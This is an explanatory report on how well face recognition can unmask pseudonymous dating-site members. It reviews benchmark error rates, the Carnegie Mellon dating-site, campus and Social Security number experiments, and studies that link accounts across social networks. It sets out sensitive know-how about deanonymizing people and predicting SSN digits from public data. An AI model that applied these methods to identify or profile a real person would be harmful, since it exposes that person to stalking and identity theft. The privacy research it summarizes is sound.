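Overlap can also distort comparisons between models. On the full test set, the researchers' own model had an error rate 3.2 times lower than a widely available public model. With the overlap removed, its error rate was only 1.5 times lower.

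IJB-C has some overlap and is also too small for the strictest thresholds. It specifies 15.6 million comparisons between different people, but they involve only about 3,500 people, so each person takes part in thousands. One person whose face the software easily confuses with others can therefore cause many false matches. When Dai and colleagues repeatedly resampled the people, the measured FMR varied about as much as it would with 2.7 million independent comparisons. At an FMR of one in a million, that gives fewer than three expected false matches, well short of ten.

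These findings concern public academic benchmarks and do not show that NIST's figures are inflated, because NIST keeps its photos away from developers. Some people in NIST's galleries may still appear in training photos from other sources, but there is no sign of an overlap like the 88.6% in MS1MV3. The study covers only one training collection. Only one person checked a sample of the suspected overlaps in IJB-C by eye, and confirmed about 69% of the cases they could judge.

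Most people on a dating site are not celebrities and are less likely to be in a public training collection. The right-hand FNMR column better indicates how a model like this one performs for them.

### Tests on photos from the web

Web photos have long been harder to match than mugshots. NIST's *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* reports the results of a competition to match less controlled photos. The winning 1:1 algorithm had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 22% at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000.

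Dai and colleagues built a newer and much larger test from WebFace42M. They removed everyone they suspected of being in MS1MV3, the training data of a public model, and sampled 150,000 of the remaining people. The test is large enough to measure a false match rate of one in 100 million.

The results depended heavily on the choice of photos. With four random photos of each person, the false non-match rate (FNMR) was 18.5% at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and 45.4% at one in 100 million. With the first four photos stored for each person, the FNMR was 0.85% and 3.2% at the same FMRs. The first photos were easier to match because they resembled one another more closely.

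The calculation for the stranger's large gallery used an invented hit rate of 90% at an FMR of one in 100 million. At that FMR, this model would have a hit rate of about 55% for pairs of photos picked at random from the web and 97% for pairs of clear, similar photos. The 90% figure was therefore plausible for the clear, similar photos but much too high for the random ones.

Some of the errors with random photos may be due to unusable photos in the collection. Among the photos that the researchers used to represent people in WebFace42M, about 3.3% showed no discernible face. If the same share of the random test photos had this problem, about 6.5% of pairs would include at least one such photo, and no software could match those pairs. People generally choose a profile photo in which others can see them, so Daniel's two photos are better suited to matching than a random pair. But neither version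 of the test measures how well dating photos match office portraits.

### How well people check the results

A person often makes the final decision, and people are worse at comparing strangers' faces than many of them expect. Grother cites a 2015 experiment by White, Dunn, Schmid and Kemp, *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software*, in which people looked for a match in lists of eight candidates and made errors on more than half of the trials with adult faces. Specially trained examiners did better than students, but passport officers who used such software at work did not.

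Training and talent seem to help, but unevenly. In a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, forensic examiners, other trained reviewers and "super-recognizers" (people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces) had statistically similar accuracy, but some people in every group did far better than others. The forensic examiners were about as accurate as the best of the four algorithms in the study, so Grother's summary that algorithms greatly outperform humans goes too far for them. However, the newest algorithm dated from 2017, and software has improved since.

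Grother expects software to have its biggest advantage over a reviewer who is tired, hurried, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. People may do better than software at telling twins apart in good images, or at ruling out a candidate because a small feature appears in only one photo. They may also do better with faces they know well. A colleague who has worked with Daniel for years might recognize him on the dating site without software, but the stranger has to compare two photos of a man they have never met.

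Police in New Jersey wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks after a face search. Grother searched a gallery of 12 million people that included Parks. Ten algorithms ranked Parks first with a high score when given a later photo of him. When given the photo of the actual suspect, five algorithms still ranked Parks first, but with low scores. A reviewer who sees only the ranking can be misled, because Parks comes first in both searches.

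### Whether the person is in the gallery

Tests that run software on stored photos leave out much of a real search. Grother and colleagues note that these tests don't cover photos that a camera would have rejected or the work of human reviewers. Tests with volunteers can include both, but cost and time limit them to a few hundred people. Testing a system in actual use is more realistic, but the testers may never find out which matches were wrong.

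None of these tests measures whether a named photo of Daniel is in a gallery that the stranger can search. NIST calculates FNIR only from searches for people it has put in the gallery, so coverage in those searches is 100%. With the 30% coverage assumed earlier, software that missed 0.35% of people, as the leading algorithm did with border photos, would raise the stranger's chance of a correct link only from 28.5% to 29.9%.

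## The dating-site and campus experiments at Carnegie Mellon

In 2011, Alessandro Acquisti, Ralph Gross and Fred Stutzman ran face searches using photos that people had posted on websites. Unlike benchmark testers, they did not know who was in the gallery. Carnegie Mellon University, where Acquisti and Gross worked, announced the results on August 1. The team presented them three days later at Black Hat, a computer security conference, and published the details in 2014.

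The experiments used PittPatt, a commercial program for detecting and recognizing faces. PittPatt came out several years before FaceNet, so the match rates reflect older technology.

### Matching a dating site to Facebook

The first experiment tested how many pseudonymous members of a dating site could be matched to Facebook profiles from the same North American city. The site, which the paper does not name, was one of the most popular in the United States. It encouraged members to post photos but warned them about giving identifying information. None of the dating profiles in the study contained a real name, phone number or address.

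The probe images came from dating profiles. The site made location data available, so the team could collect all 18,550 profiles within 50 miles of a central ZIP code. They kept the 5,818 that listed a borough in the urban area, and PittPatt found at least one face in 4,959 of them. If a profile had several photos, the program combined similar faces into a single model.

The team built the gallery from Facebook profiles. The site had no way to search for everyone in a city, so the team used Google to find profiles that mentioned the city or its universities and major institutions. This gave 277,978 profiles, some belonging to people who lived elsewhere. The team took each name and main photo from the search engine, without logging in to Facebook.

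PittPatt found one face in 80,040 of the 274,540 main profile photos and more than one in another 23,137, so it detected faces in only 38% of the photos. Acquisti and colleagues report 110,984 "unique" faces, but these counts imply at least 126,314, even if each group photo had only two. Perhaps the program dropped duplicates or faces too poor to use.

Comparing every dating profile with every Facebook face took about 550 million comparisons. The paper reports a running time of about 15 hours on four computing cores, but it also reports 21 seconds per dating profile, which would total 29 hours. Either time is short enough for an individual to run the search.

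### How people graded the matches

The experiment set no minimum score for a match, so PittPatt returned the highest-scoring Facebook face for every dating profile, even if the member had no Facebook account. People then decided which of these pairs showed the same person.

Each coder rated pairs on a five-point scale from "Definitely the same person" to "Definitely not the same person". The team mixed in test pairs with known answers and kept only coders who graded at least 30 pairs, got every test pair right, and did not disagree with the majority too often. That left 454 coders, who graded an average of about 150 pairs each. At least five coders graded each pair, with an average of nearly 14 per dating profile.

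| Rule for counting a match | Profiles matched | Share of all 5,818 profiles | Share of the 4,959 with a detectable face |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two thirds of coders called it definite or likely | 369 | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| A majority of coders called it definite or likely | 610 | 10.5% | 12.3% |

The last column is more relevant to someone who shows their face.

The 10.5% figure became the best-known result. Acquisti (2012), in *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the team had re-identified about 10% of the site's members. Sullivan, in the 2011 news report *Your face*, went further, writing that the search had "positively" identified one in 10. But fewer than two thirds of the coders supported 241 of the 610 matches (40%).

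The coders' grading also took about 260 hours in total, at an average of 14 seconds per pair, but a stranger who only wanted to identify harborfox would have needed to check just one pair.

### Photographing people on a campus

For the second experiment, the team recruited 93 volunteers from people passing through the foyer of a college building on two weekdays in a fall semester. Each volunteer sat in front of a laptop while a 1.4-megapixel webcam took three pictures, one from the front and one with the face tilted slightly to each side. The volunteers then filled in a survey on another laptop while PittPatt searched for them.

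The gallery came from the college's Facebook network. By following friend connections, the team found 27,371 members and collected 262,130 photos, in which PittPatt detected 353,234 faces. Some members were far easier to identify than others because the photos were unevenly distributed. The 14% of profiles with more than one accessible photo supplied 91% of the photos. For most other members, the team had only the main photo, and PittPatt found a face in 43% of main photos.

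Three graders compared each volunteer's pictures with the 10 best-scoring Facebook photos. All three agreed on a match for 29 of the 93 volunteers, or 31.18%. Finding these photos took an average of 2.9 seconds per volunteer.

On the third page of the survey, the volunteers also looked through a ranked list of photos and marked any that showed them, and 33.3% recognized themselves. This is stronger evidence than a stranger's opinion, because people know their own faces. However, these live searches used a smaller gallery, so the two rates come from different tests.

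Not every volunteer could have been found. All but one had a Facebook profile, but only 65.17% were sure that they belonged to the college network, and another 23.6% did not know. Acquisti and colleagues therefore put the highest possible success rate at about 89%. The graders' overall success rate of 31.18% rises to 35% when only volunteers who could have been found are counted (31.18 / 0.89), or to 48% if none of the unsure volunteers were members.

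Missing photos probably explain many of the failures. If the volunteers were typical of the network, about half of those who were members had a detectable face on their own profile. PittPatt would then have found roughly 70% of the volunteers with such a photo, but this estimate is too high if many of the matches came from friends' profiles. The sample of 93 people was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 31% match rate is wide, from about 23% to 41%.

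### What the volunteers believed about their photos

In the survey, 83.15% of the volunteers said their main Facebook photo showed them, and 47.19% believed they had not made that photo available to everyone on Facebook. They were wrong, because Facebook had made all main profile photos public in 2009. The percentages fit 89 survey answers rather than 93, which would mean 42 people were mistaken.

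One man told the researchers before the experiment that his privacy settings would prevent them from finding him. But they found him in a public photo on a friend's profile, which his own settings did not control.

A match to a photo on somebody else's profile does not immediately give the right name. The team designed a program that used friend connections to work out whose face it probably was. In a third experiment, they used the matches to predict volunteers' interests and parts of their Social Security numbers. They doubted that blurring photos in databases would help much when named photos were already public.

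### Reasons the match rates may be too high

Nobody knows how many of the 610 dating-site matches were correct, because the members had withheld their names and the researchers had no true identities to check against. The researchers reviewed the pairs that at least one coder had called a non-match, but this review relied on the same photos.

The coders often disagreed. The paper measures their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is

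κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P* is how often two coders agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The coders scored 0.40, even after the team had removed people who often differed from the majority.

If two coders each called 10% of pairs matches, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance and on 89% with a kappa of 0.40. Most of that agreement would be on pairs that both coders reject. When one coder called a pair a match, the other would agree only 46% of the time.

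Look-alikes make the task harder. PittPatt chose the most similar of 110,984 faces for each dating profile, so even the wrong candidates could look convincing. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), students erred on more than half of their candidate lists. The paper cites an earlier study in which people were right about 70% of the time with photos taken minutes apart. Ageing probably accounts for part of the difference, since the 2015 study used adult passport photos taken almost 10 years apart on average.

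The dating-site coders had the simpler task of judging one pair at a time. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person misjudges 10% to 30% of such pairs when the faces are unfamiliar. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, cite two earlier studies in which people wrongly accepted 22% and 15% of pairs showing different people as matches.

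Using several coders reduces errors if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each of five coders has a 22% chance of accepting a wrong pair, independently of the others. Out of 1,000 wrong pairs, a majority of coders would accept about 74, but at least two thirds would accept only about 10. In practice, the same close look-alike can fool most coders at once, so more wrong pairs would be accepted. The 369 matches are therefore more trustworthy than the full 610, though some may be wrong too.

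Even a correct match might not give the right name. At least a quarter of the faces in the gallery came from photos with more than one person, so the matching face could belong to a friend of the Facebook profile's owner. Some people also used false names. The paper cites a 2005 estimate that 89% of Facebook profiles on one campus network had real names. If the same share applied here, 610 correct matches would give about 543 real names, or 9.3% of the dating profiles.

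This problem affects the campus result less, because volunteers could confirm their own photos. But they sat still in front of a camera, and two of the three pictures were only slightly tilted. A picture taken secretly as someone walked past would probably have been harder to match. The graders also looked at 10 candidates per person, which gave PittPatt more chances to include the right one.

### Reasons the match rates may be too low

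Other features of the design also lowered the dating-site rate. Not every member used Facebook, and the Google search missed some of those who did. The team had only one Facebook photo per person, and that photo often had no detectable face. Logging in to Facebook might have revealed more photos.

The coders also saw only the best-scoring candidate. If Daniel's portrait had come second, harborfox would have counted as unmatched, even if a person could easily have recognized him. Coders can also reject true matches. In the study with the 22% false acceptance rate, people failed to recognize 19% of the pairs that showed the same person.

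Because some matches were look-alikes, the search may have correctly identified far fewer than 610 members. A more thorough search might have identified many others, since some photos were missing and some candidates were overlooked. The results do not show how far these two effects cancel out.

In the campus experiment, the unanimity rule may have rejected some correct matches. PittPatt also could not match volunteers whose faces did not appear in the collected photos. However, the 89% ceiling is not quite strict, because someone outside the college network could appear in a member's photo.

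### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with modern software. Acquisti (2012), in *Questions for the Record from U.S. Senator Al Franken*, wrote that "what we did can be replicated", although it would take time to rebuild the procedure and collect the data. The original program, PittPatt, was already off the market; Google had bought it a few days before the Black Hat presentation.

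The closest later test is *User profiles matching for different social networks based on faces identification* (Sokhin, Butakov and Nasonov, 2019), which used FaceNet to compare 4,675 profiles on VKontakte with 3,100 on Instagram, two social networks popular in Russia. The users had publicly linked their accounts, which revealed the true pairs. With only the profile photos, the software found 37.5% of the true pairs, and 96.3% of the matches it declared were correct. With all the users' photos, it found about 77% of the true pairs.

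Profile photos were often poorly suited to face matching. Only 57% of their faces passed one of the stricter quality filters, and some photos showed two people. But the task was easier than the one at Carnegie Mellon in one way, because the gallery had only 3,100 people and included most of the VKontakte users. When the researchers reduced the overlap to 3% to 4%, their low estimate for the real networks, only 49% of declared matches were correct, even when they used all the photos.

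The use of linked accounts also limits how far the results apply. *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (2015) criticizes earlier studies for testing only users who willingly publish such links. Pseudonymous members of a dating site may behave differently.

More recent work has the same difficulty. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which language models matched LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The test used text rather than faces, so it is not a replication of the Carnegie Mellon experiments. The researchers knew the correct matches because the users had put LinkedIn links in their forum profiles. A language model removed those links before the test. Every person they searched for was among the roughly 89,000 candidates, whereas Acquisti and colleagues did not know which dating-site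 members were in their gallery.

The original study has also influenced how companies assess risk. In *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) describe a system in which an outside partner records guests' perceived race based on their photos and first names. They rated the likelihood that an employee of the partner would match those photos to public ones as high and the impact as medium, citing the Carnegie Mellon paper for the point that such an attack would expose some users. That conclusion depends only on evidence that matching can work, not on the 10% figure.

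### Why the 10% does not apply in 2026

The 10% figure reflects both PittPatt's accuracy and the photos available in one city at one time. Face recognition software has improved a great deal since then. In *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025), three recognition models accepted between 91% and 99.6% of same-person pairs from a standard set of web photos, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. These results don't translate directly into a success rate for the dating-site search, because at that false match rate each search of 110,984 faces would return about 111 false matches. The threshold would have to be much stricter.

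Computing power is also a smaller obstacle. In 2014, Acquisti and colleagues estimated that their 15-hour job could run in under 30 minutes on a larger cloud computer, but the faster search would still miss anyone who was not in the gallery.

The number of usable photos depends on the collection method. Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman sampled 1,906 images from Facebook's public directory for *Faces of Facebook*, their 2012 webcast slides, and found at least one face in 59.7% of the images. The figure for the city gallery was 38%. Search engines, privacy settings and people's habits may have changed since then.

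The dating site in the experiment made it easy to collect the profiles of everyone near a ZIP code, but Tinder ordinarily offers no way to search for a specific person. 404 Media's *Viral ‘Cheater Buster’ Sites Use Facial Recognition to Let Anyone Reveal Peoples’* describes websites that find Tinder profiles from a photo of someone's face. The reporters confirmed that these sites could find specific people but gave no success rate. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition turns dating apps into a new surveillance front*, from October 2025, reports that nobody has independently verified some of the advertised features, such as showing when a profile was last active.

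Edited photos are probably not a major obstacle to matching. Match Group (2025), which owns Tinder, reported that 99.4% of the images examined on its platforms showed no signs of concerning AI manipulation. Most of the others came from real users who had applied filters or face-tuning apps. However, the company was looking for deceptive images and did not test face recognition on them.

The product formula gives a rough estimate of how many more dating-site members better software would have matched. If half of the members with a detectable face were among the Facebook profiles the team collected, and 38% of those profiles had a usable face, the gallery covered 19% of those members. If all 610 matches were correct, PittPatt found about 65% of the members it could have found. Software with a 95% hit rate would have raised the share of members matched from 12.3% to about 18%.

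If only 35% of the members were among the collected profiles, PittPatt had already found about 93% of the members it could have found, and the better software would match only 12.5%. The two results would fall to about 9% and 6% if half as many usable named photos were available today, and rise to about 36% and 25% if twice as many were.

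## Measurements of profiles across social networks

The number of dating-site members a stranger could identify depends heavily on how many people have a photo of their face online under their name. Some researchers have counted such photos on real profiles, and others have measured how reliably software links two accounts belonging to the same person.

### How many profiles show a face and a real name

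In June 2005, when Facebook was still a network for colleges, Gross and Acquisti downloaded 4,540 profiles, nearly all of those at Carnegie Mellon, their own university. *Information Revelation and Privacy in Online Social Networks* (2005) reports that 90.8% of the profiles had an image. The researchers checked random samples of 100 by hand and judged 61% of the images clear enough to recognize the person. Another 19% showed someone whose face was hard to make out, 8% showed a group, and 12% were jokes, such as cartoons or pictures of celebrities. Of the names, 89% looked real, 3% were first names only, and 8% were obviously fake.

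About 55% of profiles had a recognizable photo (90.8% × 61%). If people with recognizable photos were as likely as others to give a real name, about 49% of profiles had both a recognizable photo and a real name. The 61% is based on only 100 images, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 70%.

Gross and Acquisti also checked 100 images from Friendster, a social network that displayed only first names. They found 55% recognizable, and the six-point gap is small enough to be due to chance. Hiding surnames did not make people much less willing to show their faces.

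Profile pictures on Twitter were less revealing. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, collected 14,989,385 profile images from accounts that posted during nine days in March 2023, excluding accounts with the default picture. They were looking for computer-generated faces, so they first discarded images in which a detector found no face or only a small one, which left about 43%.

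That figure overcounts people because the detector also accepted drawings, statues and animals. When the researchers labeled 1,000 images by hand, 58% of those with a human face passed the filter, but so did 30% of those without one. These rates imply that about 46% of all the images contained a human face and about 27% contained one large enough to pass. The study did not examine whether the accounts had real names, so the share useful to the stranger is probably lower.

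A stranger could not use a computer-generated face to find the person behind a profile. Ricker and colleagues identified 7,723 such faces, or 0.052% of the images. They designed their detector for one popular face generator, and image generators have improved a great deal since 2023, so the share may be higher now.

### What dating profiles reveal

*User-to-User Privacy in Social and Communications Applications* (Cobb, 2019) details a study of privacy in online dating that Camille Cobb and Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington published in 2017. In a survey of 97 people who had used dating services, only one said that none of his photos showed his face. First names appeared on 62 of the profiles and last names on 8. Many people also gave their religion (64), job (45), political views (44) or school (42), and 38 disclosed information about their sexual history or preferences.

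Cobb looked up 400 Tinder users by hand to find out how easily a stranger could identify them. All were 26 years old and seeking a partner of the opposite sex, with 100 men and 100 women each in Seattle and in Atlanta. She counted a person as found only if she learned their last name, located another account or a page about them, and was sure it was the same person.

| Tinder profiles | Found | Share |
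|---|---|---|
| All profiles | 188 of 400 | 47% |
| Linked an Instagram account or listed a username | 103 of 129 | 80% |
| No link or username, but both job and school | 56 of 104 | 54% |
| No link or username, but either job or school | 28 of 106 | 26% |
| None of these | 1 of 60 | 2% |

People with less common first names were also easier to find. Among people without a linked account or username, Cobb found 59% of those with less common first names and 26% of those with common ones.

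She used neither face matching nor reverse image search, so she calls her results a rough lower bound. Of the 188 people she found, 75 had posted photos from their Tinder profile elsewhere, so a reverse image search might have led directly to those people.

Harborfox gives only his age and city, so his profile resembles those in the last row, where ordinary searches almost always failed. The photo is therefore the most useful clue for a stranger trying to identify someone like him.

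### What makes an attribute useful for linking accounts

A photo is one of several attributes that software can compare across networks. *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, by Oana Goga and colleagues, sets out four conditions that an attribute must meet to link accounts reliably:

- **Availability** (*A*) is the chance that both of a person's profiles show the attribute.
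- **Consistency** (*C*) is the chance that the two values are similar enough to pass a threshold when both are available.
- **Non-impersonability** is the chance that no impostor's profile passes the threshold.
- **Discriminability** (*D*) is the chance that no other person's profile passes it.

The researchers measure success by recall, the share of true pairs that the software finds, and precision, the share of its declared matches that are correct. For a single attribute,

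recall = *C* × *A*

If each person has at most one profile on the second network, then

precision ≤ recall / (recall + 1 − *D*)

where *D* now counts impostors among the other people. The same quantities appeared in the stranger's search under other names. Availability corresponds to the chance that a usable photo exists, consistency to the hit rate, and 1 − *D* to the FPIR.

To measure these properties, Goga and colleagues needed pairs of accounts known to belong to the same person. They took email addresses from an earlier study of spam and entered them into the networks' features for finding friends by email. They found 4,182 people with accounts on both Twitter and Facebook this way.

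| Attribute | Available on both profiles | Available and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Real name | 100% | 77% |
| Username | 100% | 38% |
| Friends | 43% | 34% |
| Location | 30% | 23% |
| Profile photo | 69% | 8% |

The photo did worst because the software, like a reverse image search, looked for copies of the same picture and not for the same face. It would have counted Daniel's beach photo and office portrait as inconsistent. The 8% therefore measures how often people reuse a picture and is weak evidence about face matching.

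For 60% of the Twitter users, somebody else on Facebook had exactly the same real name, so *D* for names was at most 0.4. With a recall of 0.77, the formula gives a precision of at most 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.6), or 56%, which means that at least 44% of matches based on names alone would have been wrong.

About 7% of people had no consistent attribute on their two profiles, so Goga and colleagues conclude that nobody could match more than 93% of these users from the public attributes in the study.

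### Why look-alike profiles lower precision

Earlier researchers had reported much better results, and Goga and colleagues traced the difference to the choice of test profiles. They first repeated the usual kind of test with 850 people who had both Twitter and Facebook accounts, comparing every Twitter profile with every Facebook profile by name, username, location, photo and friends. Their best programs found over 90% of the true pairs at a precision of 95%.

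Few people in a random sample of 850 share a name, so a program can do well by treating similar names as a match. That rule fails across all of Facebook. For a second test, the researchers therefore searched Facebook for people with the same name or username as each Twitter user, or a similar one, and found an average of about 320 candidates per user.

| Test and method | Recall at 95% precision |
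|---|---|
| Random sample | Over 90% |
| Look-alikes, same program | 15% |
| Look-alikes, program retrained with look-alikes | 19% |
| Look-alikes, best candidate accepted only if well ahead of the second | 29% |

The second test had fewer candidates per person than the first, but they resembled the right person more closely, which explains the drop. Another program, which gave most weight to names, found 23% of the true pairs on the second test, but only 4.5% of the matches it declared were correct.

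A test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs would hide this problem. In an example from Goga and colleagues, a program that accepts 90% of matching pairs and 1% of non-matching pairs has a precision of 8% when it examines 1,000 matching pairs and 999,000 non-matching ones.

On the second test, the retrained program kept its precision high mainly by relying on friends in common. About 91% of its correct matches had shared friends, compared with 17% of the true pairs it missed. When the researchers relaxed the threshold to find a third of the true pairs, the program began to accept pairs with no shared friends, and nearly all its matches were wrong.

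No reported test omits only the photo, so how much it adds to a match based on name and location is unknown. It probably added little, because only 14% of the correct matches at 95% precision had the same picture on both profiles. The same picture also appeared on both profiles in more than half of the few wrong matches, perhaps because an impostor had copied it or because the same person had two Facebook accounts.

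People did slightly better than the software. The researchers showed paid workers 200 Twitter profiles, each with the ten most similar Facebook profiles. A majority of the workers picked the right match for 40% of the Twitter profiles and a wrong one for 4%. The paper reports a precision of 96%, but 40% right and 4% wrong gives a precision of 91%. When the right profile was always among the ten, the workers found it for 58% of the Twitter profiles.

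These results may still overstate how well the software performs. The researchers searched for look-alikes only by name and username, so they could have missed strangers with similar photos but different names.

### Matching accounts by the faces in their photos

Sokhin and colleagues matched VKontakte profiles with Instagram profiles by comparing faces rather than searching for copied pictures. The VKontakte users each had between 50 and 500 public photos. Many of these photos also showed friends, partners or children, so the software first had to identify the account owner's face.

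The researchers detected every face in a person's photos, computed an embedding for each and discarded faces that were too small. They also tried to remove children, because the recognition model was trained on photos of older people and its embeddings for small children were so similar that one child could be mistaken for another. To do this, they collected children's faces from the accounts of kindergartens and photographers, averaged their embeddings and discarded any face whose embedding was close to that average.

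The software then grouped the remaining faces. It started with each face in its own group and joined two groups whenever a face in one was within a distance of 0.8 of a face in the other. Ideally, each group contained the faces of one person. The researchers assumed that owners appear in their own photos more often than anyone else, so they kept the two largest groups. They included the second because the largest might contain only copies of the same picture.

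Averaging the embeddings in these groups gave a single list of numbers for the account:

*V* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

where *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the embeddings of the *n* faces the software kept. For each VKontakte account, it looked for the Instagram account with the closest average and declared a match if the distance was below a threshold.

| Data compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
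| Real names only | 76.5% | 18.3% |
| Profile photos only | 96.3% | 37.5% |
| A random 10% of each person's photos | 84% | 33% |
| All photos, looser threshold | 99.4% | 77% |
| All photos, strictest threshold | 100% | 51.5% |

Sokhin and colleagues found twice as many pairs of profiles by matching faces in photos as by matching names. On Twitter and Facebook, by contrast, names were consistent far more often than photos. The results come from different networks and different photo tests, since Sokhin and colleagues could match two different pictures of one person.

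Matching also worked slightly better with one profile photo than with a random tenth of a person's photos, which would be 5 to 50 pictures. With a small random selection, the software often failed to determine which face was the owner's, a step it can skip with profile photos. A dating profile with a few photos of its owner is probably closer to the profile-photo test than to the test with hundreds of pictures.

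The high precision depended on about two thirds of the VKontakte users in the test having an Instagram account. If only 3.5% had one, which is within the range of the low estimate mentioned earlier, there would be 35 possible correct matches for every 1,000 VKontakte users. The software would find about 27 of them and make about 28 wrong matches. The researchers based the low estimate on the number of users who publicly link their accounts, but thought the real overlap might be closer to 30%. At that level, they expected a precision of about 80%.

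### Photos combined with other fields

A stranger can use both the face and the rest of the profile to match accounts. Halimi and Ayday (2020), in *Profile Matching Across Online Social Networks*, combined a face comparison of profile photos with username, location, gender, profile text, times of activity, interests and the mood of posts. They tested the method on two pairs of networks, Twitter with Foursquare and Google+ with Twitter. Foursquare users record places they visit, and Google+ was a social network that has since closed.

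The method first scores how similar two profiles are on each attribute. A statistical model learns how much weight to give each score from 1,500 pairs of profiles that belong to the same person and 1,500 pairs that do not. The software then matches all the profiles at once, choosing the one-to-one arrangement with the highest total similarity. This prevents it from assigning the same account to two people, but it requires a whole set of profiles, which a stranger interested only in harborfox would not have.

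Each test used 1,000 profiles from each network, and 500 people were in both sets. The software correctly paired 293 of the 500 across Twitter and Foursquare, and 306 across Google+ and Twitter. The paper reports precision and recall of 79% for the first pair of networks, and 88% precision and 89% recall for the second. But by Sokhin and colleagues' definition, finding 293 of 500 pairs is a recall of at most 59%, so the two papers' recall figures are not comparable.

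On that common measure, combining one photo with other fields found 59% to 61% of the pairs. Sokhin and colleagues found 37.5% with profile photos alone and 77% with all photos. This suggests that the other fields help, though the tests used different networks and face recognition models. Halimi and Ayday report that the username was the most informative attribute, with location and profile photo also among the strongest, but they do not give results for the photo alone.

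Without the photo, username, location and gender, the software almost never matched the right accounts between Twitter and Foursquare, and it found about 12% of the pairs between Google+ and Twitter. Accounts can also be linked without photos or profile text. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2009) used only the pattern of friendships to re-identify a third of the users known to be on both Twitter and Flickr, with an error rate of 12%.

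### Users who link their own accounts

To measure precision and recall, researchers must know which accounts belong to the same person. Usually they learn this from the users, as Sokhin and colleagues did. Halimi and Ayday used links on Google+ profiles and Foursquare check-ins that people had shared on Twitter. Someone who publishes such a link has no reason to disguise the second account and may well use the same name and picture on both.

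Goga and colleagues tested the same program on people who had listed their other accounts on Google+ and on people the researchers had found by email address. At 95% precision, it found 50% of the true pairs in the first group and 19% in the second. People in the first group also filled in more of their profiles, and 96% of them had a Twitter photo, compared with 69% of the second group.

The email method has a similar but milder flaw. It finds only people who used the same address for both accounts. Daniel could easily have opened a separate email account for the dating site, and the method would have missed him.

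The gap was about the same size in the Tinder study, where 80% of people who linked an account or gave a username could be found, compared with 31% of those who did neither. Part of that gap exists simply because Cobb could follow the links. Neither comparison involved matching faces, so neither justifies dividing a face matching result by 2.6 to allow for people who hide.

The bias may be smaller for faces than for names. Daniel can invent a username in seconds, but he has the same face on both sites. People who want to hide can still post fewer photos or none. *Exploring the Privacy Experiences of Closeted Users of Online Dating Services* (Bouma-Sims, Ananda Kumar and Cranor, 2024) surveyed 114 people in the United States who had not told some or all of their friends and family about their sexual orientation or gender identity. Respondents typically limited the photos and information in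 their dating profiles. Software that works best with hundreds of photos would probably find far fewer of these people than it found among self-linked Instagram users.

Researchers can split one person's account into two artificial profiles instead of relying on links. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* does this with Reddit users' comments, leaving a one-year gap between the halves. The researchers then know for certain which profiles match, but two halves of one account may be more alike than a person's public account and a secret one.

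The same paper argues that tests on self-linked users may exaggerate recall but should still give a fair idea of how often a careful attacker guesses wrong. That is plausible, but precision could fall even if the number of wrong guesses stayed the same. Suppose a stranger searches for 1,000 people, 300 of whom are in the gallery, and the software returns 25 wrong names. If it also finds 75% of the 300, as it might with people who link their accounts, 225 of the 250 names it returns are right, a precision of 90%. If the 300 are people who hide and it finds only 25% of them, 75 of the 100 names are right, and precision drops to 75%.

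## Experiments that recovered private facts from a face

Once a stranger knows harborfox's name, they may be able to work out facts that neither of his profiles states. The Carnegie Mellon team tested this in its third experiment by trying to predict people's interests and part of their Social Security numbers from a photograph. Medical researchers have run similar tests with brain scans and genomes, in which a match exposes health data. Other researchers have estimated traits such as political leaning directly from the face, without a match.

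### From a face to a Social Security number

A Social Security number is a nine-digit number that the US government uses to track a person's earnings. Banks and other businesses also use it to check identity, so people usually keep it private.

Acquisti and colleagues began with the campus volunteers they had matched to Facebook photos. They took the name, interests, date of birth and home town from each matching profile, if these were public. For volunteers from abroad, they used the first American college or job on the profile to estimate when and where the person had arrived in the United States.

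The birth date and home town were useful because Social Security numbers followed a pattern. According to the Social Security Administration, the first three digits reflected the state in the applicant's mailing address, and the next two were a group number. The team's algorithm combined each volunteer's details with the Death Master File, a public list of dead people and their numbers. It could estimate the volunteer's first five digits fairly well from numbers issued at about the same time and place.

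Seven months after the campus experiment, the team emailed the 29 people they had identified and offered them a $10 gift card to check the predictions. Eighteen completed the survey. The first five digits were correct for 3 of them (16.67%) within two attempts and for 5 (27.78%) within four. Random guessing would succeed within two attempts 0.0028% of the time.

The chance of guessing correctly for three or more of the 18 people is less than one in ten billion, so the method beats guessing. But 18 people are too few to show precisely how often it works. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 4% to 41% with two attempts and about 10% to 53% with four.

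These 18 people were also easier targets than most, because the team had already found their profiles, which gave the necessary details. Of the 93 people photographed on campus, the team confirmed the five digits for only 3% within two attempts and 5% within four. If the predictions were equally accurate for the 11 people who did not reply, the figures would be about 5% and 9%.

The team also listed five interests for each person. On average, 3.72 were correct (67 of 90 in total), and everyone had at least one correct. This is weaker evidence of a privacy risk because the interests came from the volunteers' own profiles, so a correct list mainly confirms that the team found the right profile. The paper also does not report how many interests would be correct by chance, and students at one college probably have many in common.

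If the first five digits of a Social Security number are correct, 9,999 possibilities remain for the last four, since the government does not issue 0000. Acquisti and colleagues considered this few enough for an identity thief to try them all.

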